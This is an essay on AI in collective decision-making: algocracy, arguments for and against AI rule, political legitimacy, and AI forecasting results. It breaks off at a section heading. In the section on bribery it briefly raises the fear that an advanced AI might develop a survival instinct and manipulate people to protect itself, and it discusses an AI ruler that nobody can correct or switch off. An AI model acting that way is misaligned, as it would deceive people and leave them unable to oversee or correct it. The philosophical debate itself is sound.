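# AI in Collective Decision-Making: From Rule by Algorithm to AI-Assisted Democracy

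## Who decides, who advises, and what autonomy means

A collective decision is a choice that a group makes and all its members live with, such as a tax rate, a planning law or the route of a motorway. Many of these decisions already involve artificial intelligence (AI). For example, *Exacerbating, alleviating, or overcoming?* (Nasi, 2025) describes a system that transcribes the Estonian parliament's meetings and software that shows members of the US Congress how a bill would change existing law. Some proposals go much further and would give an AI system final authority over public decisions, or give every citizen a personal AI that votes in their place.

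Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI is already part of political life, so the useful question is how people should engage with it and on whose terms. They consider it too simple to ask whether AI is good or bad for democracy. How people should engage with AI depends on which part of a decision the system handles, whether anybody can overrule it, and whose interests it serves, none of which a phrase like "AI in government" specifies.

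A hypothetical province lies along a river that floods, and it has money for only one of two defence schemes, which cost the same. The first raises the walls around the provincial capital, where a flood is rare but would be ruinous. The second builds basins upstream to protect a string of poorer villages, which flood every few years and lose less money each time. Engineers can estimate the damage each scheme would prevent, but those estimates don't determine how much weight the province should give to villages whose ground floors flood repeatedly, compared with a city that may suffer one catastrophe in a century.

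### The steps of a collective decision

Before anyone votes on the river, somebody puts flood defence on the agenda, ahead of schools and hospitals, and cuts the options down to two. Somebody gathers evidence about rainfall and house prices. Residents and politicians form preferences, a decision-making body chooses an option, and contractors carry it out. Years later, an auditor or a new council reviews the result and may change course. Real decisions skip steps and return to earlier ones, so this sequence is a simplification, but it shows how many separate stages there are where AI could be used.

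Every stage has examples or worked-out proposals. For the agenda, *Agora* (2026), a paper on software that teaches people to find consensus, cites the researcher McKinney's list of eleven uses of AI in citizens' assemblies (bodies of ordinary residents who debate a public issue), which includes helping to choose what to discuss. For evidence, the US Congress has a predictive model of how economic growth and the federal budget affect each other, according to Nasi. In Taiwan, the vTaiwan movement and the government used Pol.is, a system that collects opinions and looks for points of agreement, while people were still forming their views on how to regulate Uber. For the choice itself, a chapter by Talmon and colleagues in the handbook that Pournaras and colleagues introduce covers AI that fills in incomplete preferences, helps voters pick someone to vote on their behalf, and designs voting rules.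 For carrying out decisions, an example is New York's MyCity chatbot, which reportedly suggested unlawful actions to its users. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) describes a project on AI assistance for citizens that extends to the last stage, evaluating public policies.

The early steps of a decision deserve more attention than they usually get. If an AI system drew up the province's shortlist and dropped a third option, paying people to move away from the river, it would have made a large part of the decision even if residents then voted freely between walls and basins.

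### Deciding and advising

An adviser recommends a course of action, and a decider makes the choice that takes effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities, because letting a system act directly removes a chance to review the action first. People seem to make similar distinctions. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of AI agents in everyday life and work, participants judged separately how much of a task an AI should carry out, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and who should keep authority over consequential decisions.

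*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a system can influence the person who holds formal decision rights, and that routine approval without real scrutiny protects little. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) propose a definition of when taking advice becomes delegation. A person delegates when they adopt an AI system's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought of their own. Asking the system for background information does not necessarily count. They concede that nobody yet knows how common delegation is, since most studies measure intentions or self-reported use and few observe what people do.

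The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to draw the same line in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments. EU data protection law has special rules for automated decisions about individuals, so the court had to determine whether SCHUFA was making a decision or only supplying a number. It treated the score as the decision. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The court also worried that a different answer would leave applicants without protections such as the right to meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

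That test also applies to a provincial council that nearly always follows its AI adviser. But a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, because a council that checks carefully will also agree with a good adviser most of the time. We can distinguish a careful council from a deferential one by looking at cases in which the advice was wrong.

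A further vocabulary, which came out of the debate about military drones, describes how much room people have to intervene. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applies it to a tax office:

- With a human in the loop, algorithms select people for audit only when an official asks for it.
- With a human on the loop, the system sorts through data all the time and issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses by itself. Officials then choose whether to follow them.
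- With the human out of the loop, the system does everything.

Danaher's middle case still has officials acting on each order, so it is close to the first. The scale is clearer in terms of approval: a person in the loop must approve each decision, a person on the loop may override it, and a person out of the loop has no part in it. The difference between the first two matters most when everyone is busy, because an in-the-loop system does nothing if nobody responds, while an on-the-loop system goes ahead.

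None of these positions guarantees that the person understands what they are approving. Danaher uses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's distinction between interpretable systems, whose decisions people can explain in ordinary language, and non-interpretable ones, which rely on factors too complex to explain that way. An official may be poorly equipped to second-guess a non-interpretable system. The people affected also face opacity, meaning they cannot follow the reasons for the decision.

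Danaher calls the whole range algocracy, meaning governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part, whether or not people keep the final say. He builds on the sociologist Aneesh, who holds that prices constrain what people do in a market, laws and regulations do so in a bureaucracy, and algorithms do so in an algocracy. Danaher uses the term neutrally, although he also argues that algocracy threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. The term covers both the tax office with an attentive official and AI rule, in which an AI system holds final authority.

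### One AI or many, and who has the final say

Most of the proposed arrangements differ in who has the final say and in whether the AI is a single central system or many personal ones, each working for one citizen.

Under AI rule, one system has the final say, with no human above it. Technocracy divides the final say between those who set the goals and the technical experts, human or artificial, who choose policies to reach them. Nasi attributes a version of technocracy to the scholar Henrik Skaug Sætra, who would have people oversee society's direction and fundamental goals, with control and backup mechanisms in place, and let AI work out the policies. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) wrote that where people agree on ends, no political questions remain, only questions of means that "experts or machines" can settle. In the flood case, the city and the villages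 do not agree on ends, so somebody has to set the goal before a technocrat can choose policies.

The second axis separates AI mediators from AI delegates. A mediator drafts or selects statements for a group whose members take part themselves, while a delegate votes, argues or negotiates on behalf of one person. *Habermolt* (2026) reports on a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. It presents delegates as a way to overcome a limit of mediated discussion, which still needs everyone's attention.

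Delegates are hard to place on the first axis because the same program can either advise or decide. The economist César Hidalgo, for example, has proposed that each citizen have a "digital twin", software that either informs the person's decision or makes it for them. If most citizens let their twins vote unsupervised, AI systems will together decide public questions, even though no one gave authority to a central machine.

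| Arrangement | Final say | One AI or many | How it settles the flood case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rule | The AI system | One central system | The system compares the two schemes and orders one of them. |
| Technocracy | People on goals, experts or AI on means | Usually one central system | The council sets a goal, such as the fewest deaths over fifty years, and the experts or the AI pick the scheme that best meets it. |
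| Legislature with AI advice | Elected members | Usually one central system | Members read an AI analysis of both schemes, debate it and vote. |
| Deliberation with an AI mediator | The residents taking part, or the body they report to | One system per group | Residents of the city and the villages argue it out, and an AI drafts statements for them to accept, amend or reject. |
| Personal AI delegates | Each delegate, within limits its owner sets | Many personal systems | Each delegate votes for the scheme its owner would probably prefer, and the majority wins. |

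### What gives a decision the right to bind

Whichever scheme wins, some residents will pay for defences that protect somebody else, and the province will collect the money by force if it has to. A decision procedure is legitimate if it has the right to bind people in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this normative sense from a descriptive one, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber and concerns what people believe about their rulers. If residents said in a survey that they trusted an AI's choice, that would be evidence of legitimacy in Weber's sense, but it wouldn't establish that the AI had any right to choose.

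Instrumentalists hold that legitimacy comes from good results. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall, for example, judge institutions by how close they come to an ideal egalitarian distribution, and accept unequal political power if it brings society closer. M. Brinkmann, according to the *Review Of "An Instrumentalist Theory Of Political Legitimacy" By M. Brinkmann*, values consent, democracy and procedure only so far as they promote justice. Such views leave room for epistocracy, rule by those judged more likely to make correct decisions.

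They can equally support democracy. The Condorcet jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and this advantage grows with the number of voters. If three voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the chance that at least two are right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65 percent. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. This result depends heavily on the voters' independence, which shared advice could weaken. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that people who consult the same or similar AI systems may make correlated decisions.

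Joseph Raz also bases authority on what it does for people. Under his "normal justification thesis", someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working things out yourself. A sufficiently good flood planner, human or artificial, might seem to qualify. Critics including David Estlund and Cristina Lafont object that knowing best is different from having the right to rule. Raz answered that the objection shows only that superior knowledge is not enough for political authority, though it could still be necessary.

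Proceduralists hold that legitimacy comes from qualities of the procedure itself. Pure proceduralists give the outcome no weight, usually because they think people will never share a standard for judging it, and the flood case illustrates why they think so. Estlund objects that flipping a coin is also fair. The province could toss one to choose between walls and basins without favouring anybody, yet few would call that as good as a vote. Proceduralists reply that democracy offers a particular kind of fairness that a coin toss lacks. Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals, while others argue that it keeps some citizens from being subordinate to the decisions of the rest.

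Danaher holds a mixed view, which counts both the procedure and the results. He argues that someone who cared only about outcomes might accept cruelty to a witness if it made the verdict more accurate, while someone who cared only about procedure might accept a plainly harmful decision because everyone had a respectful hearing. A mixed view has to trade procedure off against results, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A person who holds it could reasonably accept an opaque system for predicting river levels but refuse to let the same system help decide whose homes to protect.

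### Three kinds of autonomy

Personal autonomy is the ability to form one's own aims and act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual requirements into competency, which includes rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which means that the desires a person acts on are in some sense their own. Autonomy differs from freedom, which concerns whether a person can act without constraint. An unconstrained person may still be acting on desires that a manipulator planted.

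Collective self-government is a people's ability to make, understand and revise the rules they live under. Its familiar form is democracy, which *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues) defines as government in which the people, rather than monarchs or oligarchs, hold political power.

Non-domination means not being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) describes it as freedom from the will of another, "even a benevolent other". The standard illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, this slave would be fairly free, and would become freer as he learned to keep the master in a good mood, which republicans (the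 philosophers who put non-domination first) find absurd.

If the province handed all its public decisions to a benevolent ruler who chose flood schemes well and left residents free to work, worship, speak and marry as they liked, their personal autonomy might be untouched. It might even grow, since families whose homes flooded less often would have more time for their own plans. But the residents would no longer govern themselves, because they would no longer make or revise the rules. They would also be dominated as long as the ruler could close the newspapers at will. Berlin used the example of a "liberal-minded despot" to argue that the question "Who governs me?" is logically distinct from the question of how far government interferes with me.

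Giving someone power over you does not always mean that they dominate you. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, even if she begs for them sooner. Bob can now thwart her, but only on terms she set, so he does not dominate her. Republican theorists disagree about how a government's power must be controlled to avoid domination. Some think it is enough for effective and commonly known rules to reliably constrain that power. Others think the people subject to it must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. An AI ruler that reliably followed published rules that residents could not change would meet the first standard but not the second. On the first view, people could therefore lose self-government without being dominated.

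The separation can also occur in other ways. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a hypothetical community in which known, non-arbitrary rules regulate every detail of life. Its members have no master but hardly any choices. Citizens can also keep every vote but lose some of their personal autonomy if manipulation produces the preferences they vote on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* compares a person in a similar position to a political leader who holds office but has no real power to make decisions.

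## The case for letting AI rule

Under AI rule, one system would choose between walls and basins for the province with the flooding river, and no council could reverse its decision. Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, connects the main argument for this kind of arrangement with Socrates, who thought that the wise had a special claim to rule but denied that anyone was wise enough to make that claim.

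Estlund set out the argument in the form that later writers use, though he opposes it. It combines three claims: political judgements such as "this tax is unjust" are often true or false, a relatively small group knows these truths much better than everyone else, and that knowledge is a strong moral reason to give the group power. Together they make a case for epistocracy. Danaher saw that people might favour giving power to an algorithm for the same reason. He also follows the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in allowing that the group or algorithm might judge better on only some decisions, and only for a time.

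With an AI system in place of the wise, and with one hidden assumption written out, the argument runs:

1. Some public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them.
2. An AI system could judge which decisions those are more reliably than any person or assembly.
3. The system would act on that judgement.
4. Whoever judges more reliably, and acts on it, should have the final say.
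5. So an AI system should have the final say over public decisions.

The third premise usually goes unstated. Estlund worries that human leaders might know what is right and still favour themselves or their friends, although he thinks good institutions and good character can often limit the damage. For an AI system, the premise assumes alignment, meaning that the system reliably pursues the aims it should have.

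### A ruler that follows its own judgement

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an AI ruler that has read everything anyone has digitised, from Confucius to patents and restaurant menus. It has also read the critics who explain how that record favours some groups over others, so it can correct for the bias. It knows from citizens' votes and data what they want, but it isn't bound by their wishes and decides for itself which preferences deserve weight and how to settle conflicts between them. Lechterman contrasts this with the writer Jamie Susskind's idea of "data democracy", in which a central system uses people's travel, purchases and searches to work out what they want, so that politicians can act on it. Lechterman's ruler could overrule a majority that wanted to mistreat a minority, but it could also overrule a majority on an ordinary matter of preference.

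He calls this ruler the "algocrat", a narrower use of the word than Danaher's because it covers only rule by AI. He aims the thought experiment at philosophers who agree that democracy is the most legitimate way to make binding decisions but disagree about why.

Some defenders of democracy are instrumentalists, who value it because they believe it produces peace, prosperity and respect for human rights. They can point out that existing AI systems are biased and that hackers or the systems' own operators could manipulate them. Lechterman accepts this but replies that engineers might remove these obstacles. If they did, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing power to AI as a moral obligation.

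Others value democracy because it expresses social equality, whereas unequal power implies that some people are wiser or matter more. Lechterman thinks this argument gives little reason to reject an all-powerful machine, because the algocrat is not a member of society. It doesn't live among the citizens or collect privileges from them, so obeying it places no citizen below another.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because somebody has to maintain the AI. If only a few engineers can retrain it or switch it off, they have a power that other citizens lack, which restores the hierarchy. If all citizens share that power, the AI no longer has the final say. AI rule avoids the egalitarian objection only if nobody can correct the AI, and then it dominates everyone equally.

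Lechterman also considers a reply based on self-determination. People in a democracy can see their social world as partly their own work, which they could not do under the algocrat, however comfortable their lives were. He is unsure how much this should count, since many people might gladly give it up for a large reduction in injustice. Anyone who makes this reply must also explain what voting does for a villager who is always on the losing side and may already find it hard to see the province's policies as her own.

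### Right answers when values conflict

A democrat might reject the argument's first premise by denying that political questions have right answers. The economist Kenneth Arrow leaned this way, partly because he feared that belief in an objective social good could justify government by an elite. Estlund advises against it. He calls denying political truth "deep and exotic business" and argues that a defence of democracy shouldn't depend on it. He also means "truth" in a very modest sense. As he puts it in a later paper, *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust.

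But AI rule also needs right answers to most of the questions a government faces, including those where reasonable values conflict. Suppose the provincial capital has a 1 percent chance each year of a flood costing €3 billion, an expected loss of €30 million a year. The villages have a 20 percent chance of a flood costing €100 million, an expected loss of €20 million. If each scheme fully prevents its flood, the walls save more money. But a lost euro hurts a poor household more than a rich one, so the province might count village losses more heavily, and at any weight above 1.5 the basins prevent the larger weighted loss. An AI system could estimate both expected losses far better than the province's engineers, but it could not determine from rainfall records or house prices whether 1.5 is too high.

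A defender of AI rule can answer that there is a correct weight, and that a system familiar with everything written about distributive justice is more likely to find it than a tired councillor. That may be true, but it would be hard to check, because events don't confirm or refute a moral weight as they do a forecast. If several weights are defensible, knowing more can help rule out the indefensible ones but can't settle which of the rest to use. The first premise is safest for decisions in which one option, such as a wall that would collapse in a moderate flood, is worse on every count, but people seldom fight over those decisions.

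### How well AI judges policy

Human experts set a lower standard than one might expect. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. This led Tetlock to wonder what the word "expert" meant. One way to find out who knows better is to ask people to estimate the probabilities of future events, then score their estimates afterwards. The best performers are known as superforecasters.

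A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on the institute's test, ForecastBench, while superforecasters scored 0.081. Language models had already overtaken the median member of the public, who had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year. The models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute expected them to match superforecasters in late 2026.

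They were slightly early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting a wide variety of events, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

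Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good. The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The benchmark's questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are also unlike those decision-makers bring to the company.

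Metaculus meets the first objection by having bots and professionals forecast at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots, as a team, trailed ten professionals by an average of 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. On ordinary forecasting questions, then, the best AI systems are about as good as the best people, and well ahead of most voters and probably most legislators.

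Choosing a policy requires a different kind of forecast. The province needs to know what will happen if it builds the basins, and what will happen if it builds the walls instead. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts like these among the remaining challenges. They are hard to test because the province will build only one scheme, so nobody will observe what the other would have done. Forecasters can build a track record on conditional questions whose conditions come true, but that record doesn't directly show whether the rejected policy would have been better.

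The forecaster Robert de Neufville used to doubt that language models could match the best people on social and political questions, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the edge of human knowledge. AI has since solved important open problems in mathematics. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks that this has refuted his doubt and that AI forecasters are close to top human performance. His inference seems right as far as it goes, since the mathematical results show that these systems are capable of long, original reasoning. But a proof is correct or not whoever reads it, and other people or a computer can check it line by line. A flood policy depends on incomplete data and on how residents react to it, its results take decades to arrive, and people will still disagree about whether they were good. Success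 in mathematics therefore removes one reason to doubt AI's political judgement, but the forecasting scores are more direct evidence of how good that judgement is.

Results from professional work have a similar gap. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* cites a 2025 experiment in which individuals using AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. The experiment measured people working with AI, so it supports using AI as an assistant at least as much as it supports letting AI rule. Much of a politician's work is also unlike forecasting or an innovation challenge. Lechterman's examples include striking compromises with other officials, managing staff and meeting the people a decision affects. He accepts that an advanced AI agent might one day do all of it better than most humans.

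### Knowledge scattered among millions

Some of AI forecasters' accuracy may also come from other people. ForecastBench includes the current prediction-market price with some of its questions, and Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether any forecaster did better than that price. Of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard that August, 442 did worse, and none beat the price once Dominus corrected for running so many tests. The superforecasters did not beat it either. A market price combines what many traders know, so a system that relies on one is using their knowledge.

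This resembles an old objection to central planning. In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could run an economy by setting prices and adjusting them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that the board would never have the information it needed. He conceded that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, which in the flood case would cover hydrology. But there is also "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or, in the province, which culvert blocks with leaves every November. Statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in important ways. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make decisions that depend on such knowledge, and that he should learn what he needs to know about the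 rest of the world from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, and hardly any of them need to know why.

Machine learning weakens this objection in two ways. First, it can capture knowledge that people can't put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) starts from the fact that experts often can't describe how they decide, though their actions reveal it. A model that learns from their decisions can write out the underlying rules for novices. Second, AI can handle far more information at once than any planning board. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, point to Walmart, where central managers with live sales data replaced store managers in deciding what each store would stock.

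They also model the choice between central and local control. A headquarters oversees *N* sites and can process information from *K* of them in time to act. Directing the sites together multiplies the value of local effort by λ, while a local manager acting alone could realise only a fraction α of the uncoordinated value. Once local knowledge can travel, central control is more efficient if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

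With 100 sites, α at 0.2 and a headquarters that can follow 25 of them, central control is better only if coordination multiplies the value of local effort by more than about 4.8. If AI lets the headquarters follow all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2. Flood defence is a plausible candidate for central control, because holding water back upstream lowers the river in the capital. But as long as only local managers have the crucial knowledge, in the same model it is better to leave control with them, partly because people put more effort into learning about a place when they control what happens there.

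Goldfarb objects that knowledge can also move outward. A café owner with a capable AI system could do the demand forecasting that once required a head office, and so might no longer need one. He is also wary of drawing conclusions about whole political systems from a model of the firm. In *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, published in Khaleej Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu takes Hayek's point to be that even an all-powerful language model could not handle the true nature of dispersed information.

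A harder problem is that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people act. A villager may not know what she would accept to leave her house until someone makes her an offer. Simulations have not yet settled whether a central system could manage without such discoveries. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares a central planner with more dispersed arrangements and gives the planner a noisy signal of demand, but it does not yet test them all on a common problem of discovery. Hayek's objection is now much weaker where knowledge is recorded, as in sales records, sensor readings and repair logs, but it remains strong for what people want, particularly when they haven't yet had to choose.

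### Speed, stamina and bribes

Another argument for AI rule concerns how a ruler works more than what it knows. Lechterman reports the argument that automated politicians don't get tired, are hard to bribe, and can process large libraries of information quickly and reliably. Supporters can add that a system could apply the same standard to every village.

Any competent AI would have speed and stamina, whatever its aims. These are advantages only if the aims are good, because a tireless system would pursue a bad goal just as persistently. Consistency can also be a disadvantage. If thirty district officials assess flood claims, they will make different mistakes, some of which will cancel out, whereas a single system that undervalues farm buildings will do so in every claim.

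Resistance to bribery depends much more on alignment and security. Nobody can bribe a program with cash, but somebody may be able to hack it, retrain it or feed it false data, and corrupting the province would then mean reaching one system instead of a whole council. Lechterman also mentions the fear that advanced AI might develop a survival instinct and manipulate people to protect itself. Such a system could be immune to bribery and still be a worse ruler than a corrupt councillor, whom voters can at least remove.

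Even a perfectly aligned system could advise the province instead of ruling it, and the province would still get all of the analysis and most of the speed. To justify giving the system the final say, its supporters must show that human review makes decisions worse, because people do more harm by rejecting good advice than they prevent by catching bad advice. That could be true, especially in an emergency that leaves no time for a vote. It is less likely for a flood scheme that will take years to build, where much of the delay may come from listening to the people whose land it will cover.

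### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund's main reply, which he also makes to Raz, is that an AI system would have no right to rule even if it judged better and acted on its judgement. As the philosopher Jason Brennan explains on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Estlund accepts that political questions have correct answers and that some people know them better than others. He rejects only the step from knowledge to authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know which operation you need, but her right to perform it comes mainly from your consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. It is fair to ask "you might be correct, but what makes you boss?" of anyone who offers expertise as that basis.

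Estlund holds that a justification for coercing people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Nazi views don't qualify, but people can be mistaken and still qualify. He argues that even if the pope has direct access to God's will, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he applied this to proposals to give economists or college graduates extra votes. A reasonable citizen might suspect that educated people share biases that cancel out the benefits of their education. Even if she is wrong, her doubt is reasonable, which is enough to defeat the proposal.

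He thinks democracy passes his test in the way a jury trial does. A proper verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, because the procedure tends to get things right and everyone qualified can see that it does. He adds that democracy has to do better than chance and better than any other generally acceptable procedure, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate procedure available.

This reply applies less neatly to an AI system than to a class of graduates. Lechterman stipulates that nobody would doubt his algocrat's intellectual superiority, and a long public record of accurate forecasts could make it unreasonable to doubt the system's predictions. But that record wouldn't show whether the system gives the right weight to poor villages. On that question, a reasonable citizen could still distrust the company that trained it or the texts it learned from. Estlund's objection is therefore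 weaker for predictions but still strong for values. Danaher raises a separate worry that people could not follow the system's reasons.

One answer from defenders of epistocracy is that Estlund's test would rule out democracy too. Mulligan argues in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* that a reasonable person can also doubt that ordinary voters are competent, and any reasonable doubt is enough to fail the test. A democrat can reply that the two doubts are different, because equal voting doesn't require anyone to accept somebody else as their superior. But that reply only concerns equality, and Estlund also needs everyone to be able to agree that democracy is accurate.

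In Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan agrees that expertise gives nobody a right to rule. He argues instead that incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others, so incompetent voters or legislators should lose power whether or not anyone else has earned it. This avoids the expert/boss fallacy, but it makes a weaker case for AI rule than the original argument did, because it only sets a minimum standard of competence. A legislature that met the standard would keep its authority even if an AI system could judge better.

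## Whether AI rule could be legitimate

Suppose an AI system has made the river province's public decisions for ten years, and has made them well. It built the basins, the villages stayed dry, and auditors found no bribes or favouritism. Even people in the capital admit that no council they remember did as well. If this arrangement is still wrong, the fault must lie in how the province makes its decisions. Residents may be unable to understand the reasons for a decision, or to do anything about it if they reject those reasons.

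### The argument from opacity

Danaher set out the best-known argument of this kind in 2016:

1. A legitimate decision procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He was thinking of data-mining software in places like tax offices, and he explicitly set aside the possibility of machines seizing control of a government, but AI rule would be the extreme case of what worried him. He also separated this worry from privacy, because people might agree to every use of their data and still have no idea why a system picked them out for an audit.

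Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. People have traditionally stored similar items together so that anyone can find them. Amazon's "chaotic storage" software instead assigns each barcoded item to whatever shelf has room, which reduces waste and moves stock faster. But nobody could keep track of where everything is, so workers filling orders have to follow routes that the software plots. They know what the system is for and may well approve of it, yet they can't find their way around the building without it. Danaher borrows Evgeny Morozov's phrase "invisible barbed wire" for this kind of dependence. He expects it to grow gradually in government too, as officials adopt simple systems because they work and end up with ones that nobody can understand.

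Danaher thinks legitimacy requires more than taxpayers knowing that the software looks for likely evaders. The state can use force against them, and to treat them as equals it must let them examine and challenge the factors the software relies on, though not every technical detail. He expects this to be hard because companies and agencies keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that no programmer wrote, and each new program is built on older ones by other teams.

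The first premise may be too strong. Few citizens understand their own tax code, so the premise could rule out democracy along with AI rule, which is the complaint Mulligan makes about Estlund's test. Danaher accepts that citizens already depend on experts to translate difficult ideas, but he regards this as a compromise that we should probably overcome if we can. It would be easier to defend a weaker premise that somebody outside the government, such as a journalist or a claimant's lawyer, must be able to work out the reasons for a decision and contest them. Tax codes meet that requirement, but an AI ruler whose reasons nobody could trace would not.

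### Resisting the systems or living with them

Morozov proposes political resistance, including sabotage of the systems. Danaher doubts that this would work, because data-collecting technology is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it. His main objection is moral, because resistance could sacrifice the systems' benefits. Software helps electricity grids make better use of renewable energy, and it can spot connections between financial records that an understaffed tax agency would miss. Resistance could also make government less fair. Zarsky argues that automated profiling may protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and he suspects that some of the unease about automation comes from majorities who benefit from that bias. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful design could reduce them.

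Danaher therefore looks for ways to keep people involved while still using the systems, and the most obvious is human review. An EU directive of the time gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz wanted to add notice, a hearing and an appeal to an impartial judge. Danaher objects that if nobody can interpret the system, a reviewer can check very little. If only experts can interpret it, citizens and judges will have to trust the experts' account of what it does, which would replace algocracy (rule by algorithm) with epistocracy (rule by experts).

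Another possibility is to improve citizens' memory and reasoning. In a 2013 paper, Danaher suggested that drugs or brain implants could do this, and could stop a cleverer elite from taking over if everyone had access to them. Three years later he found this inadequate, because raising everyone to the level of the cleverest humans would make them equal to one another but wouldn't help them follow a system that sorts billions of data points in ways no human can.

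Advocates of "sousveillance", or watching from below, want citizens to record the authorities with cameras and other devices. Danaher quickly dismisses this idea, since a recording can show how an official treated someone but not why the software recommended that treatment.

Danaher takes more seriously the idea of giving each citizen a personal AI that interprets the government's systems for them. But governments and large companies control the big datasets, and most people would depend on somebody else to build their assistant. They might also defer to it. Danaher reports that in chess teams pairing a person with a computer, top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too often. Some philosophers hold that a tool can form part of its user's mind, in which case the assistant's understanding might count as the citizen's own. Danaher answers that people who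 use a calculator don't consciously follow the calculation, and he thinks legitimate participation requires conscious understanding. A more radical proposal would merge people's brains with the systems. He considers this fanciful and adds that it might dissolve the separate individuals whose participation was worth protecting.

Personal assistants have improved greatly since 2016, so the point about data is now weaker, but the point about depending on whoever builds them still applies. Danaher tentatively prefers a combination in which the law would permit only systems that the ablest humans can understand, and enhancement would bring everyone else up to that level. He is not optimistic that the enhancements will arrive in time.

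Danaher judges legitimacy by results as well as procedure, so a large enough improvement in results could in principle make up for the loss of participation and understanding. He doesn't specify how large. Any estimate should compare AI rule with an elected council that hears advice from the same AI. If the council would follow the advice in 90 decisions out of 100, AI rule changes only the other ten. If the AI is right in seven of those and the council in three, AI rule produces four more good decisions, but residents give up their say in all 100. That could be worth it if one of the four averted a catastrophe, but the gain is much smaller than it would be over a council without AI advice. Keeping the council wouldn't make decisions easier to understand, however, because an opaque AI's advice is as hard to follow as its rulings.

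### Systems that explain themselves

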